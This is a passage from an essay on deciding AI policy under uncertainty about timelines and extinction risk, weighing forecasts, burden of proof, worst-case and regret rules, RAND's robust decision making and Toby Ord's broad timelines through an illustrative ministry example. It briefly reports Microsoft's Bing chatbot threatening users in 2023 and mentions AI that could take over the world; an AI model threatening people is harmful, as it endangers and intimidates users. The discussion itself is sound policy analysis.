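Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score may also raise the estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those out because the people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

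That mixes up the two questions. The burden of proof belongs in the threshold for acting, which is higher when acting by mistake does more harm. Someone who also ignores the doubts on one side when estimating the probability counts the burden twice. If the ministry believed the probability was 40 percent but wrote down 30 because it felt that those who wanted to prepare had to prove their case, it would wait and raise its expected loss by 4.

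The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how anyone can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. Another pointed out that even with a reliable probability, an official wouldn't know what a policy would change. For asteroids, she can ask how likely an impact is if nobody does anything. For AI, it isn't clear what "nobody does anything" would mean, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of business.

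They do recommend that governments adopt measures that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and that governments become quicker to respond to new evidence. Officials can do this without resolving the dispute about extinction, though they would have to resolve it to decide on a ban on open models.

### When uncertainty sounds like safety

Another argument is that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine and we can carry on as before. Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", and in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction from AI is a distant possibility like every other imaginable future, and that we should therefore "take the plunge".

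Alexander considers three better versions of the argument, and none convinces him. The first is that the starting probability should be very low because no major invention has ever killed everyone. But someone could reply that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests a very high starting probability. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1 percent. But that assumes all hundred are equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by thinking of more futures. The third is that the chance of a danger counts as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Against this, Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had studied the question.

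He is less convincing when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. The ministry can't give 50 percent to arrival in the next five years, 50 percent to the five after that and 50 percent to some later date. The probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, the same fault he found in the argument about a hundred futures.

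Cowen's examples better support a different argument, that caution can do harm. People who held back fire or the printing press until they understood the consequences would have lost a great deal. This argument would raise the threshold for acting, but it would not show that the danger is unlikely. Telling the ministry to wait because no forecast can be trusted is still a choice, and given the ministry's losses, waiting is better only if the probability of arrival is below one third.

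The opposite mistake is to accept any policy if the disaster it might prevent is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1 percent risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the underlying idea that people should take a warning seriously at a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. The engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. The paper answers the comparison with Pascal by arguing that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject those estimates, but even the superforecasters' estimate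 of 0.38 percent is about one chance in 260.

### Preparing too much or too little

Sarma and colleagues expand on the arguments for and against the earlier claim that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and better organised countries may pull ahead. Some of what an early programme produces would also be useful if transformative AI arrived much later. But money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and badly designed rules may prevent people from using today's AI for defence or leave a few large laboratories with most of the power.

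They add that people can see the harm of preparing too little and know whom to blame for it, while the harm of preparing too much is spread out and slow to appear. An official who fears blame may therefore underestimate the harm of preparing too much.

These are disagreements about the ministry's cost of 20. If 8 of that went on things that would be useful anyway, such as trained staff, the real cost would be 12 and the threshold would fall to 20 percent. If the hidden costs of 10 considered earlier were added instead, the real cost would be 30 and the threshold would rise to 50 percent. A ministry that puts the probability at 25 percent should prepare in the first case and wait in the second, so an audit of the programme's real cost could be worth more to it than a more accurate forecast of the date.

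Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to base security policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared does much more harm than building the means of testing too early. This advice does little harm when preparing is as cheap as building those means, but following it for an expensive programme means counting the loss from being unprepared twice, once in the threshold and again in the date. If the ministry believed the probability was 25 percent but planned as though it were 50, it would prepare when it should wait, and its expected loss would rise by 5. Narayanan and Kapoor's mistake about the burden of proof is the same error in the opposite direction.

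### Rules that produce evidence

Narayanan and 19 co-authors also argue in *Science* that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*). They want governments to treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to investigate it quickly. Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, notes their point that what counts as credible evidence varies between policy areas. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments could help scientists reach a consensus, including on what scientists don't yet know.

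Bommasani and others (2024) said that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence. Companies decide what to reveal, and when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens.

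Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". By the mid-1960s, though, there was already strong evidence that smoking causes cancer. The comparison shows how an industry can misuse a demand for proof, but not that the evidence on AI is equally strong. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business interests that it didn't disclose. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the article's argument.

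Most usefully, they distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what companies may do, for example by banning a food ingredient. Process regulation makes companies document and report information, for example on a nutrition label. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to go ahead with a reporting rule. They list 15 process measures, such as registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, recording how much computing power developers use and protecting whistleblowers.

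So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to generate evidence, and Casper and colleagues accept that a costly restriction may have to wait for that evidence. The ministry's case shows why a low standard of evidence can be right for a reporting rule. The ministry gave a 40 percent chance to the objection that the trend is only a spending boom, and settling that objection was worth 5.6. If making developers report their spending and computing would settle it in time, the rule would be worth adopting at any cost below 5.6, even though the ministry has not proved that AI is dangerous or that it is coming soon.

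Casper and colleagues call the drawbacks of registration practically negligible, saying only that some companies might do more paperwork than intended. They don't measure this burden, and 15 such rules together might burden a small company much more than one. They respond that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as assessing risks. This is a good answer for the largest developers, and a reason to apply the rules to them first.

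## Choosing when no single probability is agreed

So far, the ministry has responded to every doubt about a forecast by writing down a new probability. Sometimes its advisers won't supply a single probability. One says only that the chance of advanced AI within five years is somewhere between 10 and 50 percent, and another says that any number would be made up. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like this, where the people involved in a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to consequences.

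### When a range is enough

The ministry should first check whether the disagreement would change its decision. It already knows that it should stage its spending if the probability is anywhere from 19 to 51 percent, so an adviser's estimate of 20 to 50 percent is precise enough.

A range of 10 to 50 percent is nearly as good. Within that range, staging would give the ministry an expected loss at most about 3 higher than the best option. This largest gap occurs at 10 percent, where waiting is best. The largest gap is 10 for waiting and 14 for preparing. Staging is within 5 of the best option at every probability from 4 to 70 percent.

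Sensitivity analysis means varying an uncertain number to see whether the answer changes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes it as the most common way of dealing with deep uncertainty.

### The worst-case rule

If the advisers reject even a range of probabilities, the ministry can use a rule that needs no probability of arrival. The table shows the results of two such rules, along with the expected loss if the probability of arrival is 25 percent. The numbers are again illustrative, and the staged option's losses are averaged over the cases where the warning sign appears and those where it doesn't.

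| Option (illustrative) | Loss if AI arrives | Loss if it doesn't | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Staged option | 72.9 | 6.4 | 72.9 | 12.9 | 23.0 |

The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The ministry would prepare, because it could then lose no more than 60.

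The main objection is that the rule ignores likelihood. Even if the chance of arrival were one in a thousand, the ministry would prepare, with an expected loss of 20, rather than wait, with an expected loss of 0.1. If preparing and waiting were its only options, it would pay up to 60 for the programme, although the programme is worth only 15 at a probability of 25 percent. The climate review calls decisions made by this rule "often too conservative".

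Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss a related complaint, that the rule concentrates on the state with the worst outcomes, however bad they are. Whatever the ministry chooses, it is worse off if AI arrives than it would be under any option if AI doesn't. The waste from preparing for AI that never arrives therefore has no effect on which option the rule selects. Puppe and Schlag also show that in cases like this, someone can ignore the bad state altogether without violating the axioms that John Milnor used to characterise the rule in 1954. The ministry could therefore satisfy those axioms while ignoring the possibility that AI arrives, in which case it would wait.

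The ministry can also apply the rule to a range of probabilities by comparing each option's expected loss at the least favourable probability, which for all three options is the highest one. Whoever sets the top of the range therefore determines the choice. The ministry should stage its spending if the range ends at 50 percent and prepare if it ends at 55 percent.

### The regret rule

Regret is how much more the chosen option loses than the option that turns out to be best. If AI arrives, preparing is best, so the regret is 12.9 for staging and 40 for waiting. If AI doesn't arrive, waiting is best, and the regret is 6.4 for staging and 20 for preparing. The regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is staging, whose largest regret is 12.9, compared with 20 for preparing and 40 for waiting.

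Unlike the worst-case rule, this one considers the cost of preparing for something that never happens. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Iverson (2012) applied it to climate policy without assuming probabilities for how much carbon dioxide warms the planet or how much damage that warming does.

Its main fault is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that costs 45 and cuts the loss from arrival to 5. The ministry would lose 50 in total if AI arrived and 45 if it didn't. The crash programme is now the best choice if AI arrives, so the largest regret from staging rises to 22.9. The largest regret is still 20 for preparing and is 45 for the crash programme, so the rule now selects preparing. An official who wanted to prepare could therefore get that result by adding a more expensive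 option to the list. Comparing expected losses avoids this problem, because a new option doesn't change the expected losses of the old ones.

The ministry's case for staging under the regret rule is also weak because it depends on trusting two other probabilities. The averages of 72.9 and 6.4 assume that the warning sign appears before 70 percent of arrivals and in 20 percent of cases with no arrival. An adviser who refuses to give a probability of arrival may also reject those percentages. Without them, the ministry has to consider an arrival with no warning, when staging loses 103 and preparing loses 60. The largest regret from staging is then 43, and the rule selects preparing.

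Some rules that seem to avoid probabilities still rely on them. One treats every state as equally likely, so its answer depends on how the states are divided, which is also the fault in Scott Alexander's 50 percent. If the two states are arrival and no arrival, the ministry should stage its spending. If someone splits arrival into "years one and two" and "years three to five", the probability of arrival rises from one half to two thirds, and the ministry should prepare. Another rule lets the decision maker choose how to weight each option's worst and best outcomes. Arrival is the worst outcome for all the ministry's options, so choosing the weight on the worst outcome is the same as choosing a probability of arrival.

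### Robust decision making

These rules compare a given set of options. Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, also helps improve those options. RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future* defines a robust strategy as one that "performs sufficiently well over a wide range of plausible futures".

The method starts with a proposed plan and works backwards to the assumptions the plan depends on. Officials, analysts and people with a stake in the decision agree on their goals, the actions available and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record where it fails to meet the goals. They use statistical software to look for the few conditions that best explain the failures. The officials revise the plan to cope with those conditions, weigh what the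 changes would cost and test the plan again. They repeat this until they are willing to accept the remaining failures.

Lempert and colleagues describe how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND researchers tested the plan under 200 sets of assumptions about the period to 2030. The plan failed in about 120 of them, where failure meant a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 percent above the best estimate.

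The researchers had varied six factors, and a combination of three explained the failures: precipitation declined by at least 10 percent, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

The researchers then tested a version in which the agency would compare expected supply and demand every five years and take action if the gap grew too large. This changed nothing the agency would do in the near term, but it cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency adopted these reviews and also chose to expand recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Doing everything on the researchers' list at once would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. According to Lempert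 and colleagues, the analysis helped win support even from people who doubted climate change, presumably because they didn't have to agree on how likely it was.

The 120 failures don't mean that the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing, because nobody had weighted the cases by how likely they were. A wider range of rainfall would also have given a different count. The improvement was in a model, and the people who reported it had developed the method. They give no figures for what the agency later spent or saved. Still, most of the improvement came from the five-year reviews, which work much like the ministry's staged option.

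### A narrower task for forecasters

Once analysts know the conditions under which a plan stops working, forecasters only have to judge whether those conditions are likely. Lempert and colleagues' other example shows how much easier this can be. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know whether this would save taxpayers money.

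RAND researchers varied 17 factors over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee, which Congress later renewed, would cost taxpayers money. Almost any other assumption about the share would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Nobody could forecast the exact share, but it was much easier to judge whether Congress would pay nothing at all after a disaster.

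The ministry can also look for a boundary. Suppose its advisers disagree about both the probability of arrival and how often the warning sign would appear before an arrival. The table shows how often the sign must precede an arrival for staging to be the best option, if false alarms stay at 20 percent.

| Probability of arrival (illustrative) | Share of arrivals the sign must precede for staging to be best | Best option if it falls short |
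|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Even 100 percent is not enough | Wait |
| 20 percent | 67 percent | Wait |
| 25 percent | 52 percent | Wait |
| One third | 37 percent | Wait or prepare |
| 40 percent | 53 percent | Prepare |
| 50 percent | 68 percent | Prepare |
| 60 percent | 79 percent | Prepare |

Advisers whose probabilities run from 20 to 50 percent can all support staging if the sign would appear before at least 68 percent of arrivals. The ministry can then stop asking them for a date and ask whether the sign is reliable enough to meet that threshold. Its own assumption of 70 percent is only just above the threshold, so it should probably examine the sign more closely before spending more on forecasting the date.

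Testing a few scenarios may not reveal such a boundary. A study of the Pecos River in New Mexico used only five scenarios. This saved computing time, but RAND says it made the thresholds that would help officials decide harder to identify.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal, recommends using the method for AI policy and generating tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author knew of nobody doing this. The proposal warns that where everyone keeps information secret, warning signs may appear only when it is already time to act, and that think tanks using versions of the same model could all fail in the same way. A more basic difficulty is that the water agency could draw on long experience of how rain reaches rivers and aquifers, but nobody has a comparably tested model of how AI develops. With a bad model, a computer could locate a boundary precisely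 but in the wrong place.

Sarma and colleagues suggest a less formal approach, in which governments plan for the early arrival of AGI as defence planners do for a conflict over Taiwan, without first settling how likely it is. This is sensible while governments are only drawing up plans. When several plans compete for the same money, someone has to judge, at least roughly, which dangers are more likely.

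### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, Ord instead keeps the probabilities but spreads them widely. Well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that most of the others are very unlikely to be right. Many of them, including Kokotajlo, give wide ranges themselves.

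Ord's own median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Sarma and colleagues say the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts has narrowed. That is consistent with Ord's wide interval, because forecasters' medians can move closer together while each forecaster remains very unsure.

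Even a distribution this wide is enough for the ministry to choose between staging and waiting. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years would make staging slightly better than waiting (19.7 against 20) if his definition matched the ministry's. His definition is probably stricter, in which case the ministry's probability should be higher and the case for staging stronger.

He expects officials to make two mistakes with a wide distribution. One is to pick whichever date suits them because the experts can't rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts are more certain, which probably won't happen until the changes have begun and only crude responses are possible.

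Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI risk may hedge too much and neglect projects that take five years or more.

If AI arrives late, the world will also be different by then. By 2035 there may be different leading companies and technology, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Work designed around today's politics would be less useful, while slower projects would have had time to grow. One of Ord's examples is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. He co-founded it in 2009, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. He guesses that when someone's best option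 takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives early. His examples are all successes, though, and such an estimate would also have to count slow projects that failed.

### Objections to the portfolio

Several readers accepted the wide distribution but drew different conclusions from it. One argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less and because the reader thought early arrival would be more dangerous, which makes work on it more valuable. Work aimed at early arrival also usually helps if AI comes late, more than work aimed at late arrival helps if AI comes early. The same reader gave a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. Ord's 20 percent is for a different milestone, but the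 gap is large enough that some of their disagreement about strategy may come from disagreement about dates.

Another reader doubted that planning for early arrival is harmless if AI comes late, because AI companies have used the same belief to justify pushing ahead with more powerful systems. A third thought that people working on AI risk hedge badly by putting too much effort into making AI safe and too little into delaying it, even though delay matters most if AI is coming soon.

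Some objected to the milestone. Ord's examples of dramatic change include AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress, and these could arrive years apart. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. A forecast of when AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs, for example, might depend on how hard the last 1 percent of jobs are, and people may keep some of those for legal or personal reasons. This is a fair answer for someone planning a career, but a ministry that has to recognise the event when it happens needs a more exact definition.

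### Why a group can divide its effort

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what one person should do with what a community should do. Suppose AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving early. Quick work helps only if AI arrives early, and slow work helps only if it arrives late. The first person to do either kind of work adds 10 units of good if AI arrives at the right time for it, the second adds 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth.

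Someone working alone should spend all her time on slow work, which is worth 7 on average. Quick work is worth 3, and splitting her time equally would be worth about 5. If ten people all reasoned as though they were alone, they would all do slow work, and their combined work would be worth 38.5 on average but useless if AI came early. With seven people on slow work and three on quick work, the average rises to 42.4, and the group achieves something no matter when AI arrives.

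A newcomer should therefore consider what other people are already doing as well as the most likely date. If nine people are doing slow work and nobody is doing quick work, a tenth person would add 0.7 by joining them and 3 by starting quick work, even though early arrival is less than 50% likely.

The ministry can spread some of its money in the same way, for example between monitoring AI and training staff. It can't divide its main programme if half a secure data centre would protect nothing. A community of researchers and funders can divide its work much more easily, but only if its members know what the others are doing. Ord says he isn't sure whether people working on AI risk now focus too much on early arrival, because it is hard to know everything they are working on.
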